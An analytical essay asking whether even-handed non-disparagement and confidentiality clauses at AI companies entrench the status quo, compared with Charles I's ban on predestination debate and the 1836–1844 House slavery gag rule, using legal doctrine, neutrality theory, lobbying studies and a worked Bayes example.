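# Do neutrally worded non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses at AI companies protect the status quo? A comparison with the House slavery gag rule and Laud's ban

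## Two historical bans on debate and the contracts of AI companies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing risked shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, value the shares at nearly $2 million.

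Kokotajlo gave his reasons in an online thread started by simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, who suggested that someone compensate him. He wrote that the shares would have made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth, and that he gave them up so that he could criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. OpenAI then backed down. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told former staff six days after the news site Vox reported on the exit agreement that it had not cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so.

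Contracts of this sort are among the many rules that keep people from discussing a subject. Some of these rules look even-handed because they forbid arguments on both sides or bind both parties to the same silence, but it is harder to say whether they are even-handed in practice. Two much older bans offer some evidence. In the 1620s, Charles I of England banned disputes over certain doctrines of the Church, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives had a rule against considering petitions about slavery.

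### What the contracts contain

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say negative things about a company, whether or not they are true. A former engineer who has signed one breaks it by telling a reporter that the company rushes its safety tests, even if that is true. The U.S. Code's *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 law that limits such clauses in disputes over sexual harassment and assault, defines them as promises not to make "a negative statement about another party" in connection with the contract or dispute, without requiring that the statement be false. IRMI's *nondisparagement clause*, an insurance glossary entry, gives a looser definition that covers derogatory statements that are false, injurious or both. According to the entry, the clauses often have no time limit and may be mutual, meaning that the employer makes the same promise about the employee.

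According to Vox's first description of OpenAI's agreement, quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and a signer who even acknowledged that the agreement existed was in breach.

By contrast, a confidentiality clause, which lawyers also call a nondisclosure clause, is a promise not to disclose defined information, whether favorable or harmful to the company. An engineer who reveals that an unreleased model did very well in a secret test breaks this clause without disparaging anyone. The information covered depends on the contract, so a clause may protect a single technical design or nearly everything an employee sees at work.

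Kokotajlo kept his freedom to call OpenAI reckless by refusing the exit agreement, but he still could not disclose everything he knew, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied. People disagree about how much such obligations alone restrain a critic. One participant in the LessWrong thread considered confidentiality agreements ordinary business, because people who sign them can still talk about whatever they learned elsewhere, and thought non-disparagement agreements far worse. Another replied that signers rarely feel comfortable judging what they may legally say, so they share almost nothing about the organisation. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a similar complaint in June 2024. In an open letter that Sayidali and colleagues quote, they objected that broad confidentiality agreements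 "block us from voicing our concerns".

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and vested equity is the part an employee has already earned. Fidelity's *What is vesting?* explains that vesting usually depends on time served. An employee granted 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years owns 2,000 of them after two. At a young technology company, vested shares can be worth far more than the salary, and employees tend to regard them as pay they have already received.

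The last contract term is the general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, often along with other promises. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, includes a sample in its *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. In the sample, a worker accepts some weeks of severance pay and in return settles "any and all causes of actions or claims" arising from the job. Under the guidance, the employer must give something extra in exchange for the release. Holiday pay that the worker has already earned does not count, because she is entitled to it whether she signs or not.

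That requirement helps show what was unusual about OpenAI's terms, under which people had to sign to keep what they already owned. It does not settle whether the terms were lawful, because the EEOC wrote its guidance about discrimination claims, and a promise of silence may raise other legal questions.

### Charles I and the quarrel over predestination

A gag rule forbids people to raise or discuss a subject, often inside a body that would otherwise decide on it. For example, a town council might bar its members from bringing up rent control. Laud's ban in England covered debate about who goes to heaven.

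Predestination is the doctrine that God decided before anyone was born who would be saved. Calvinists, the followers of the French reformer John Calvin, held that God makes this choice freely and that nothing a person does can earn or change it. Arminians, named after the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius, taught that God offers grace to everyone and that each person can accept or resist it. The difference mattered to ordinary churchgoers, who might hear from one preacher that God had already decided who would be saved and from another that everyone in the church still could be.

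Charles I tried to end the quarrel by decree. In June 1626 he issued *A Proclamation for the establishing of the Peace and Quiet*, which ordered all his subjects in England and Ireland, especially clergymen, not to raise doubts or publish opinions about religion beyond what the Church had already established. In November 1628 he added a declaration, printed at the front of the Thirty-nine Articles, the Church's official statement of belief. The text, in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The King's Declaration*, forbids anyone to preach or print so as to "draw the Article aside any way", and threatens university teachers who dispute "either way" with royal displeasure and the censure of a church court. Neither document mentions predestination by name, but contemporaries knew that the declaration's phrase "curious and unhappy differences" referred to the dispute over it.

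Later writers usually associate the ban with William Laud, a bishop who rejected Calvinist teaching on predestination, but the orders went out in the king's name. Charles made Laud Archbishop of Canterbury, the senior post in the English Church, in 1633. The orders lost their practical force around 1640, when Parliament arrested Laud, but the declaration stayed at the front of the Articles.

### The House of Representatives and the slavery petitions

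A petition to Congress was a written request to remedy a grievance, signed by anywhere from one citizen to many thousands. The First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the right to send one. The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, used that right to ask for the abolition of slavery in the District of Columbia and the new territories (Gruberg, 2009, *Gag Rule in Congress*). Many people believed that only a constitutional amendment could end slavery in the states, but Congress alone governed the District, so the petitioners chose to target it, reasoning that Congress could outlaw slavery there (U.S. Senate, *Gag Rule*).

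The Society began its petition drive in 1834, and the number of petitions rose sharply. In May 1836 the House resolved to lay every petition relating to slavery on the table, meaning it would set them aside without debate or further action. The first resolution covered a single session, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and the House renewed it each session until 1840, when it made the gag a standing rule. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* notes that later Congresses passed stricter versions. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving as a representative from Massachusetts, fought the rule from the start, and the House repealed it on his motion in 1844.

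The rule applied only to the House. Citizens could still collect signatures, and did, but a member who tried to read their petitions aloud was out of order. The Senate had rejected a formal ban in March 1836, partly because many senators feared it would make the abolitionists look like defenders of civil liberty.

### The proposition

Wikipedia's article on gag rules discusses these two bans together and adds that, in practice, even an impartial ban on advocating or opposing a policy will entrench the status quo, and that this is usually intended. The article gives no proof and cites no study. The claim is somewhat plausible, but people repeat it as though it were obvious.

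The remark contains a claim about intention and a claim about effects. The claim about effects is that even an even-handed ban on arguing for or against a policy tends to entrench the status quo. The question of intention can wait, because a ruler who wants only quiet may still tilt the outcome. According to the passage about Laud that Wikipedia quotes, he had roughly this motive and cared less about promoting his own theology than about suppressing the religious fury that had done so much damage across Europe.

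To entrench a policy is to make it harder to change than it would be if people could argue about it freely. This makes the claim hard to test, because nobody can rerun the 1830s without the gag rule. Slavery in the District outlasted the rule, but it might have lasted just as long with open debate in the House. A policy that collapses during a ban is not a clear counterexample either, since open debate might have ended it sooner. And because the claim is only that such bans tend to entrench policies, one exception would not refute it. The useful evidence is who fell silent, who kept talking, and what each side wanted from the body or person in charge.

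### The status quo and the incumbent

"Status quo" here means the policy, practice or doctrine in force when a ban begins. The incumbent is the party with the power to decide or enforce. People confuse the two because incumbents often favor the status quo, as they did in the House in 1836. Slavery was legal in the District of Columbia, and a majority made up of Southern members and their Northern allies wanted no debate about ending it. By protecting the status quo, the gag rule also protected that majority's position.

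In England in 1626, Calvinism was the customary view, but Charles favoured the Arminians. Under Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, the leading clergy had broadly agreed on a Calvinist view of predestination, and Charles's father, James I, had opposed the Arminians. The ban should therefore have helped the Calvinists if even-handed bans protect the status quo, or Laud and his friends if such bans protect whoever enforces them.

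The Church's official doctrine was also less definite than what its clergy preached. In 1595 the bishops had endorsed the Lambeth Articles, nine statements written mainly by a noted Calvinist and meant to settle the Church's teaching on predestination, but Elizabeth refused to authorise them. That left the Thirty-nine Articles, and Charles noted in his declaration that men on every side took these to support their own view. An order to keep to the official text might therefore preserve the status quo in official doctrine but undo it in preaching.

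At an AI company, the incumbent is management, which decides what to build, how much to test it and when to release it. The status quo is whatever the company currently does. A critic who wants more testing than the company now does is challenging both.

AI companies often change what they do, so a critic may be the one defending the status quo. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch that they call risky. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, an objection to a launch is an argument for leaving things as they were. A contract that kept such a critic quiet would help management make the change. Someone who asked only whether the contract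 protected the status quo would miss this benefit to the company.

### A crown, a legislature and an employer

The three cases also differ in kind, which limits how far a finding about one applies to the others. Charles commanded people who had never agreed to be bound, and he could punish them through the courts. The House voted to restrict its own proceedings, and members who opposed the rule and lost could try again the next session. The rule did not apply to newspapers or public meetings.

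An AI company can restrict the speech only of people who sign its contracts, and it has no control over what legislators debate. The First Amendment restrains government, so it does not stop a private employer from asking for silence, and a person who signs normally gets something in exchange. But the contract can apply in more places than the gag rule did. A congressman under the gag rule could denounce slavery in the street outside the Capitol, whereas a former employee under a lifelong non-disparagement clause may not criticise the company in the street, in print or anywhere else the contract covers.

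The gag rule and the contracts also differ in whom they silence. The gag rule kept members of the House from debating slavery in the District of Columbia, which they had the power to vote on. Most employees of an AI company have no vote on its decisions, but they know how the company works, and legislators, regulators and customers don't. A contract can keep that knowledge from those groups while management goes on deciding as before.

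The strongest reason for treating the contracts more leniently than a royal command is that employees agree to them. But their agreement counts for less the more they would lose by refusing, and for Kokotajlo, refusing seemed to mean giving up most of his family's wealth.

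## What makes a restriction on speech neutral

One defence of a contract that requires silence is that the signer consented to it. Another is that the contract is neutral, but people mean at least five different things when they call a restriction on speech neutral, and a rule can be neutral in one sense and one-sided in another.

### Five meanings of the word

A rule is viewpoint-neutral if it restricts all opinions on a subject alike. In an example from Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, an ordinance against all speech about the Iraq War would be viewpoint-neutral, but an ordinance against criticising the war would not, because it would restrict only the war's opponents.

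A rule is neutral between speakers if it restricts everyone in a dispute equally. Suppose a town forbids residents to discuss a planned road at public meetings but lets the developer talk about it. The rule is viewpoint-neutral, because residents may neither praise nor attack the road, but it is not neutral between speakers. A mutual clause, which binds both sides, is meant to be neutral between speakers.

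A rule is neutral between subjects if it does not single out a topic. *Regulations of Speech Intended to Affect Behavior* (Barnes, 1985) uses highway billboards as an example. A state that bans all billboard advertising treats every subject the same, while a state that bans only alcohol advertisements singles out one subject.

Anyone can check a rule for these kinds of neutrality by reading it, but judging its aim or effect requires evidence from outside the text. A rule is neutral in aim if the people who made it were not trying to help one side win. A headteacher might ban talk about an election because pupils keep fighting over it, or because she fears that her own candidate will lose, and the rule could be worded the same way in both cases.

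Finally, a rule is neutral in effect if it doesn't change either side's chances of winning. Suppose the critics of a product launch would have a 40% chance of delaying it after open debate. If a gag cuts that chance to 20%, the gag is not neutral in effect, even if its wording is fair and its purpose innocent.

### One company, four wordings

Imagine a company whose staff disagree about whether its new model is safe. Management wants to restrict talk about the question, and its lawyers draft four versions of a rule:

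- Staff may not criticise the model's safety.
- Staff may not comment on the model's safety, favourably or unfavourably.
- Neither staff nor management may comment on the model's safety.
- Staff may not disclose any internal information.

Under the ban on criticism, an engineer may tell a reporter that the model is the safest ever built but may not say that it is dangerous. Sunstein (2025), in *Free Speech*, gives nearly the same example of a government rule that lets people praise the president but not criticise him. The ban is therefore not neutral between viewpoints. It also binds only staff and covers only one subject, so it is not neutral between speakers or subjects either.

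A rule that forbids staff to say publicly whether a model is safe is viewpoint-neutral. But management can still announce that the model is safe, and no employee may respond.

A clause that also silences management is neutral between speakers as well as viewpoints, although it still singles out one subject. Few companies would accept it, because they could no longer advertise their safety record. Under an ordinary mutual non-disparagement clause, the employer promises only not to disparage the employee, so it can still praise its own model.

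The ban on disclosure is neutral between viewpoints, because it covers both good and bad test results, and between subjects, because it covers the marketing budget as well as the safety tests. It is not neutral between speakers, because management can publish whatever internal information it likes. Unlike the other wordings, it restricts facts more than opinions. An engineer may say she thinks the model is unsafe, as long as she reveals nothing internal.

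| Wording | Viewpoints | Speakers | Subjects | Aim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism by staff | No | No | No | Depends on motive | Almost certainly not |
| No comment by staff | Yes | No | No | Depends on motive | Wording cannot settle it |
| No comment by staff or management | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on motive | Wording cannot settle it |
| No disclosure by staff | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on motive | Wording cannot settle it |

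Management might adopt any of the four because it fears lawsuits or because it wants its critics quiet. The effect depends on who would otherwise have spoken, what they know, and who makes the decision when nobody speaks.

### Bans on a whole subject in American law

American judges have explained what is wrong with a ban that restricts both sides of an argument. They were interpreting the First Amendment, which binds governments and not private employers, but some of their reasons apply to anyone with the power to forbid discussion of a subject.

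Courts call a law content-based if it restricts speech because of what people are saying. *First Amendment 101* (2026), a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union, includes laws that target a particular subject in this category. A government that restricts private speech in this way must usually show that the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

Bans on a subject fit awkwardly into this scheme because they depend on content without preferring an opinion. The legal scholar Geoffrey Stone addressed this problem in *Restrictions of Speech Because of Its Content* (1978). According to Barnes, Stone divided these bans by breadth. Some cover broad classes of speech, as when Chicago prohibited picketing near schools on every subject except labour disputes. Others cover a single issue or a small cluster of issues, as when a city refused political advertisements on its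 transit cars. Stone suggested that courts treat broad bans like other viewpoint-neutral rules but treat narrow bans as severely as bans on an opinion, partly because this would be more consistent and easier to administer. If a government issued the invented rule against all comment on one model's safety, courts following Stone's suggestion would presumably treat it as severely as a ban on an opinion.

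The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a ban two years later, in *Consolidated Edison v. Public Service Commission*. In January 1976 Consolidated Edison, a New York electricity company, enclosed with its bills a leaflet arguing that the benefits of nuclear power far outweighed any risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the company to enclose a rebuttal. When the company refused, the group asked the state's Public Service Commission to make it allow opposing views in its envelopes. Instead, the Commission barred utilities from using bill inserts to discuss political matters, including the future of nuclear power. The Commission defended the order as fair because it covered all discussion of nuclear power, "whether pro or con".

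The Court struck down the order by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that a government choosing the permissible subjects of public debate gains "control over the search for political truth". He did not argue that the ban secretly helped one side of the nuclear debate, but he held that courts must look closely at any rule based on content, to make sure that officials have not suppressed a view merely because they dislike it.

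Equal treatment alone could not have produced this result. The law professor Martin Redish observed that a government that banned all expression would be treating everyone equally. Barnes adopts this argument and therefore adds that a restriction should not distort what the public hears. Stone's later work likewise lists distortion of debate and improper motive, along with equality, as possible reasons to distrust content-based rules.

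The Commission's order was also less even-handed than it sounded. It bound only utilities, and the utility that prompted it had taken one side on nuclear power. In a separate opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens distinguished a neutral rule about controversial issues from a restriction on the utilities' own opinions, and considered both unconstitutional. But he thought the majority had overstated its principle, since officials may sometimes limit the subject of speech. His example was a student scolded for discussing the World Series during a lesson on the First Amendment.

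The majority also allowed exceptions where the government is running its own facilities and the speech could disrupt them. A military base may keep out partisan political speeches, and a city may refuse political advertisements on its transit system. The Commission, however, was regulating a private company's envelopes. By loose analogy, an employer resembles the military base when it forbids political arguments in the office. Forbidding a former employee to discuss its products anywhere, for life, goes well beyond running its own premises.

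In *Content Under Pressure*, Kozel (2022) doubts that courts follow the principle they recite. He finds that content-based laws survive in many settings and that the core of the doctrine is a ban on punishing people for their opinions. He finds strict treatment of topic bans harder to justify. There may be good reasons to worry about a ban on speech about abortion, he writes, but they do not include "burdening one side of a debate while privileging the other".

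Kozel is right about the wording of a ban on speech about abortion. But if even-handed bans tend to entrench the status quo, such a ban does burden one side, the people who want the law changed.

Wright (2023), in *Changing the Subject in the Free Speech Class*, calls the distinction between subject and viewpoint illusory. This seems too strong, since anyone can tell a ban on criticism from a ban on all comment, but some rules do blur the line. Barnes describes a township that banned "for sale" signs to try to stop white homeowners from leaving as neighbourhoods integrated. The ordinance named a kind of sign, but in effect it restricted one message, because people hardly ever put up signs to say that a house isn't for sale.

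A neutral-looking rule can fall heavily on one message. In 1975, the scholar Kenneth Karst predicted that courts would examine the effects of such rules as well as their wording. They mostly did not, according to Stone (2008) in *Kenneth Karst's Equality as a Central Principle in the First Amendment*. The Supreme Court did excuse the Socialist Workers Party from disclosing its campaign contributions, because disclosure could have devastated a small party with a history of harassment, but Stone counts few such decisions.

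### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates the main positions. A policy has a neutral justification if the basic reason for it does not involve judging one way of life better than another. It is neutral in effect if, measured from a suitable baseline, it does not make one way of life more successful than its rivals, or if the state offsets any advantage the policy gives.

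Patten also separates a policy's justification from its aim, which is the outcome it is supposed to bring about. A company might aim to silence its safety critics only because it expects bad publicity to lower its share price. This justification is neutral in Patten's sense because it does not depend on whether the critics are right, but the aim of silencing them is not neutral.

It is easy to give a neutral justification for a one-sided policy. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion the official one. They don't know whether it is true, but they expect its link with the state to make citizens respect the state more. Their reason favours no religion, yet most people would still call the policy one-sided. Similarly, a company could justify its ban on criticism without judging the critics.

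Making a policy neutral in its effects is nearly impossible. The philosopher Alan Montefiore held that being neutral in a conflict means doing one's best to help or hinder the parties equally. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality, pointed out how much it would take to compensate everyone whom a policy sets back. In *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept*, Zellentin (2009) illustrates Raz's objection with speed limits, which inconvenience people who love driving fast, though nobody thinks the state must compensate them with more Formula 1 on television.

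In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka defended liberal neutrality but did not take it to mean equal results. Zellentin reports Kymlicka's argument that even basic liberties help some ways of life more than others. In a free society it is easier to live as a hermit than as a socialist in a commune, because the socialist has to persuade others to join. Patten concludes more generally that nearly all policies have non-neutral effects, including policies that almost every liberal supports.

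A rule can hurt one side without being unfair. A time limit on speeches hurts whichever side has the more complicated case, but that is not a reason to abolish time limits. Similarly, evidence that a clause weakens safety critics would show that its effect is not neutral, but would not by itself show that the company should drop it.

Whether a restriction has a neutral effect also depends on the baseline. Zellentin describes a father who stays out of a fight between his children, so the weaker one loses. Staying out may be acceptable if the children are testing their strength, but not if they are deciding who gets a toy. She warns that equal impact, measured from the present situation, can protect an arbitrary status quo. The same applies to a gag at a company. If critics had a 5% chance of being heeded before the gag and still have a 5% chance after it, the gag is neutral in effect, but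 it leaves them at the same disadvantage.

Patten proposes comparing how a policy treats the parties, without requiring that they do equally well. A town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few people play cricket to make up a game. A company that forbids both staff and management to comment also treats them equally in this sense, whichever side benefits.

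Zellentin thinks that equal treatment requires some attention to results. In her example, a school has good, neutral reasons to require a uniform and chooses red, the principal's favourite colour, although some pupils hate red. She considers the harm morally relevant if the school could easily have avoided it, if the same pupils keep losing such decisions, and if they had no fair chance to argue for another colour. These conditions provide a workable reply to the objection that every rule has unequal effects. For a contract, the corresponding questions are whether a narrower clause would have protected the company's secrets equally well, whether safety critics are repeatedly disadvantaged, and whether employees had any say in the terms.

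### Which clauses could be neutral

A non-disparagement clause is one-sided on its face because it restricts criticism but not praise, like the invented ban on criticism. A close legal parallel is the federal law in *Schacht v. United States* (1970), which let actors wear American military uniform on stage only if the portrayal did not tend to discredit the armed forces. As Stone recounts, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a uniform in a skit against the Vietnam War, because under the law people were free to praise the war but could be imprisoned for opposing it.

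Stone notes that the government could have removed the inequality by letting either every actor or no actor wear the uniform. A company could likewise make its non-disparagement clause viewpoint-neutral by also forbidding praise, but few companies would want to silence their most enthusiastic employees.

A confidentiality clause has a much better claim to being neutral in its wording, because it bars staff from disclosing good and bad test results alike. But the company can still release the good results itself and withhold the bad ones, so the clause does not ensure that the public hears both.

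Zellentin adds that a neutral party must not itself be part of the conflict. A company that disagrees with its staff about the safety of its own model is part of the conflict, so however it drafts its clause, at most the clause can be neutral, not the company.

The two historical bans are closer to the invented rule against comment either way, because Charles I's declaration and the House resolution of 1836 each covered both sides, although the House later changed its text. The bans are therefore better evidence about confidentiality clauses than about non-disparagement clauses, which openly restrict only one side. The comparison with confidentiality clauses is still loose, because both bans prohibited debate on a subject, while a confidentiality clause allows debate but prohibits disclosing the facts.

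## Why an even-handed silence can favour one side

Whether a ban on discussing a subject burdens both sides equally depends on what happens while everyone is silent. Suppose an AI company tests each new model for two weeks before releasing it. Some engineers want six weeks, and other staff think two is plenty. To end the dispute, management forbids everyone, including itself, to discuss how long the tests should last. The next model is still released after two weeks of tests, so the ban favours the staff who were content with two.

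The argument that such a ban favours management has four premises:

1. Unless someone makes a decision, present practice continues.
2. People who want to change the practice have to persuade others.
3. A ban on discussion therefore costs them more than it costs people who like things as they are.
4. The incumbent can still get its way by means other than argument, such as making appointments, releasing products and controlling information.

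Without the last premise, the argument shows at most that the ban protects the status quo. Because of the incumbent's other powers, a ban can also help management when management wants a change. It can order testing cut to one week, for example, and the ban forbids the engineers to object. Charles I's ban may have worked this way against the customary Calvinism of the English Church.

### What happens when nobody decides

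Policies tend to stay as they are, at least in Washington. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took a random sample of 98 federal issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for four years. Their book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, reports that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. An earlier paper from the project, *Goals, Salience, and the Nature of Advocacy* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2006), reports no case among the 98 in which a supporter of an existing policy did nothing and was then surprised.

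One of their cases was criminal justice reform. Dozens of civil rights organisations had formed coalitions, and several had published research on racial disparities in prosecution and punishment. The issue drew 37 news stories during one session of Congress, compared with 16 for the median issue. Even so, nobody introduced a major bill, and the opponents of reform did not bother to organise.

But some practices end unless people speak up for them. Congress passed only a temporary moratorium on internet sales taxes, so keeping it required fresh support when it ran out. The House had to renew its gag rule every session until 1840. A company's safety team may be in the same position if its budget comes up for renewal every year. A ban on discussing safety could then end the team without anyone having argued against it.

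The law can also change what silence leads to. If an AI company needed a regulator's approval before releasing a model, and nobody could discuss the model's safety, the regulator would have no information to judge it by and the model would presumably not be released. The company would then be the one that needed to talk. But where a company may release a model unless somebody stops it, silence lets the release go ahead.

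People easily overlook that silence can favour one side, because leaving things alone looks neutral. In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) argues that American constitutional law wrongly treats the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan. In his view, the law partly created present arrangements, including who owns what, so a government needs reasons for keeping them as well as for changing them. One of his examples is broadcasting, where property law already helps determine who can speak, so a government that merely enforces it is still regulating speech. By the same reasoning, a gag that leaves a company's tests at two weeks when its engineers want six is not neutral merely because nothing has changed. Management has to justify the current length, just as the engineers have to justify a longer one.

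In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a 1994 review of the book, the law professor Robert Bennett complains that Sunstein stretches the idea of the status quo to cover property, preferences and even widely held beliefs. He also points out that Sunstein defends private property, arguing that stable holdings let people plan and keep them independent of the state. Stability may well be a good reason to keep a practice, but a company that bans discussion of the practice keeps its staff from asking whether the reason is good enough.

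The choice of baseline also affects whether a payment for silence looks like an offer or a threat. Bennett imagines a government that lets a landowner use his beach only if he stops criticising the government. Since he already has a right to the beach, the condition takes something from him. A new welfare payment on the same condition is harder to classify, because the recipient had no prior right to the money. The comparison also applies to private contracts, although the constitutional rule does not. OpenAI's terms on vested shares resemble the condition on the beach, while ordinary severance pay resembles the welfare payment.

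### Who needs to argue

In Washington, the two sides don't rely equally on argument. Inertia would matter less if they did. *The Structure of Policy Conflict* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2006) reports that most of the 98 issues had a simple structure, with one side proposing a change and another defending current policy. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) compares what the two sides did.

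| | Defenders of the policy | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted members of Congress or their staff | 73% | 85% |
| Drafted legislative language | 23% | 48% |
| Made at least one positive argument | Under half | Over 70% |
| Named inattention or lack of support as a difficulty | 17% | Over a third |

Challengers had to show that their alternative was good, while for defenders it could be enough to raise doubts about it, and 45% of the defending sides made only negative arguments. Defenders also tried to keep attention low and the conflict small. A gag does this for them by rule, so they don't have to work for it. The figures probably understate the gap between the two sides, because the study left out people who felt so safe under current policy that they never mobilised.

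In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose result depends on whether the crowd joins in. The losing side wants to draw the crowd in, and the winning side would rather it stayed out. Nearly all theories about politics, he wrote, have something to do with "who can get into the fight and who is to be excluded" (quoted in Hojnacki 2004). Engineers who have lost the internal argument about testing could take it to customers, reporters or legislators, while management loses little if those people never hear about it.

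A ban also restricts defenders of the status quo. In the Washington study, they were more likely than challengers to circulate research, testify before committees and contact government agencies. But much of what they say responds to other people's proposals, so they have less need to speak if the ban keeps people from making proposals.

The study covers open debate, so it can show which side relies more on talking but not how much a ban would take away. A ban would sometimes take away very little, because the challenger would have lost anyway. Dell, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other large firms lobbied against limits on exporting powerful computers but failed to persuade senators who never wanted to look soft on defence, so a rule against discussing export controls would hardly have hurt them.

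Challengers can also act without arguing. An engineer might run four extra weeks of tests in her own time, or a whole team might refuse to work on a launch. Such action mostly helps people whose work the company cannot easily replace, and even they will usually have to explain what they want.

A more serious objection to the argument is that outsiders may speak instead. If a university researcher can make the case for six weeks of testing as well as the engineers can, silencing the engineers does their side little harm. This is plausible for arguments of principle. But the researcher can say only that two weeks seems short, because she doesn't know that testers were still finding serious faults in the last model on the fourteenth day. A confidentiality clause therefore lets outsiders make the critics' case but keeps the best evidence for it from them.

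### What the incumbent can do without arguing

The management that banned both itself and its staff from discussing how long the tests should last can still set the release date, promote engineers who think two weeks is enough and choose which test results reach the board. The ban restricts the engineers more, because they have almost no other way to influence the decision.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz describe a use of power they call "nondecision-making", which limits decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They thought researchers who looked only at the decisions a community made would miss it. They borrowed Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the way any political organisation brings some conflicts into the open and keeps others out.

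Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town, which the study called Springdale. The school administrators had grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its business by unanimous vote and that few professionals held leading posts. Nobody outvoted them or turned them down, so a researcher who read only the minutes of the town's meetings would have found no dispute.

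This raises a problem of evidence, because a decision that nobody made is hard to study. Bachrach and Baratz answer that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the pressures that keep it from being raised. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that they do not distinguish issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that stay hidden because of a more general bias. The distinction matters for contracts because dropping a clause should free engineers to talk if the clause is what keeps them quiet, but may change very little if they keep quiet because their colleagues admire speed and dislike complainers.

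Threats do not always work. According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat gives power over a person only if he knows what is expected of him, sees the penalty as a loss, believes the threat is real and cares more about what he would lose by disobeying than about what he would give up by complying. OpenAI's terms failed to meet the last condition with Kokotajlo, who valued his freedom to criticise above his shares. Issues kept out of public debate can also enter it, as the demands of Black Americans did in the South around the time the two men were writing. People in charge must then use their advantages openly, which puts those advantages at risk.

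Some incumbents also need to argue their case. A management that must win over a regulator, or persuade reluctant engineers to stay, would suffer under a ban that actually bound it. The premise that incumbents don't need to argue holds best where management can decide alone, as it can at most companies when scheduling a release.

### When silence helps both sides

An agreement to drop a subject can leave everyone better off. Holmes (1988), in *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission*, mentions old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who avoid talking about Israel so that they can stay friends. Even talkative professors do not talk about their drinking problems or marriages at faculty meetings. Holmes argues that such silences can be healthy because a group can attend to only so many things at once, and one bitter question may use up the time for all the others. Airing that question may also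 offend some members so deeply that they never cooperate properly again.

An AI company could make the same case. Two engineers who disagree about whether anyone should build very powerful AI may still design a good safety test together if they don't keep reopening that question.

Holmes's friends differ from the engineers in the testing dispute. The friends have no decision to make about Israel, so their silence favours neither of them. Each gives up the same thing, and either can raise the subject again without losing money. In the testing dispute, the company keeps releasing models after two weeks, so the people who favour two weeks get what they want for as long as the silence lasts. The faculty example also has a limit, because a professor's marriage is not his department's business but his drinking is if he supervises students in a chemistry laboratory.

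Holmes also says only that dodging an issue keeps it from absorbing everyone's attention "at least for the time being". His argument supports a rule that keeps a quarrel out of meetings until a fixed date, when the company has to settle it. It gives much less support to a former employee's lifelong promise of silence, because that person no longer attends the meetings.

His broader theory suggests a way to tell useful silences from harmful ones. In *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's 1995 book of the same name, St. John explains that Holmes defends restraints on the majority by what they do for democracy, and holds that a democracy must limit its own power to decide in order to work properly. By that test, a gag that keeps tempers cool while people gather facts may be justified, but one that keeps the facts from the people who need them is not. A gag may also fail to keep the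 peace. According to *Causal inference and American political development*, the House gag rule soon backfired because its opponents successfully presented it as an attack on white northerners' right to petition.

### What a listener can learn from silence

A gag affects the people who would have listened as well as those who would have spoken. If nobody who works at a company warns of danger, outsiders may feel somewhat reassured, but how reassured they should be depends on whether the staff could have spoken.

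Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden problem, and that one insider would know about it. If there is a problem, she has an 80% chance of revealing it when she is free to speak and a 10% chance when she is under a gag. If there is no problem, she always stays silent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a problem once the listener has heard nothing:

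P(problem | silence) = P(problem) × P(silence | problem) ÷ P(silence)

For a free insider this is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1), or 0.04 ÷ 0.84, which is about 4.8%. For a gagged insider it is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1), or 0.18 ÷ 0.98, which is about 18.4%. The same sums are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 companies:

| | Insider free to speak | Insider under a gag |
|---|---|---|
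| Problem, and the insider warns | 160 | 20 |
| Problem, but silence | 40 | 180 |
| No problem, and silence | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of a problem, given silence | 4.8% | 18.4% |

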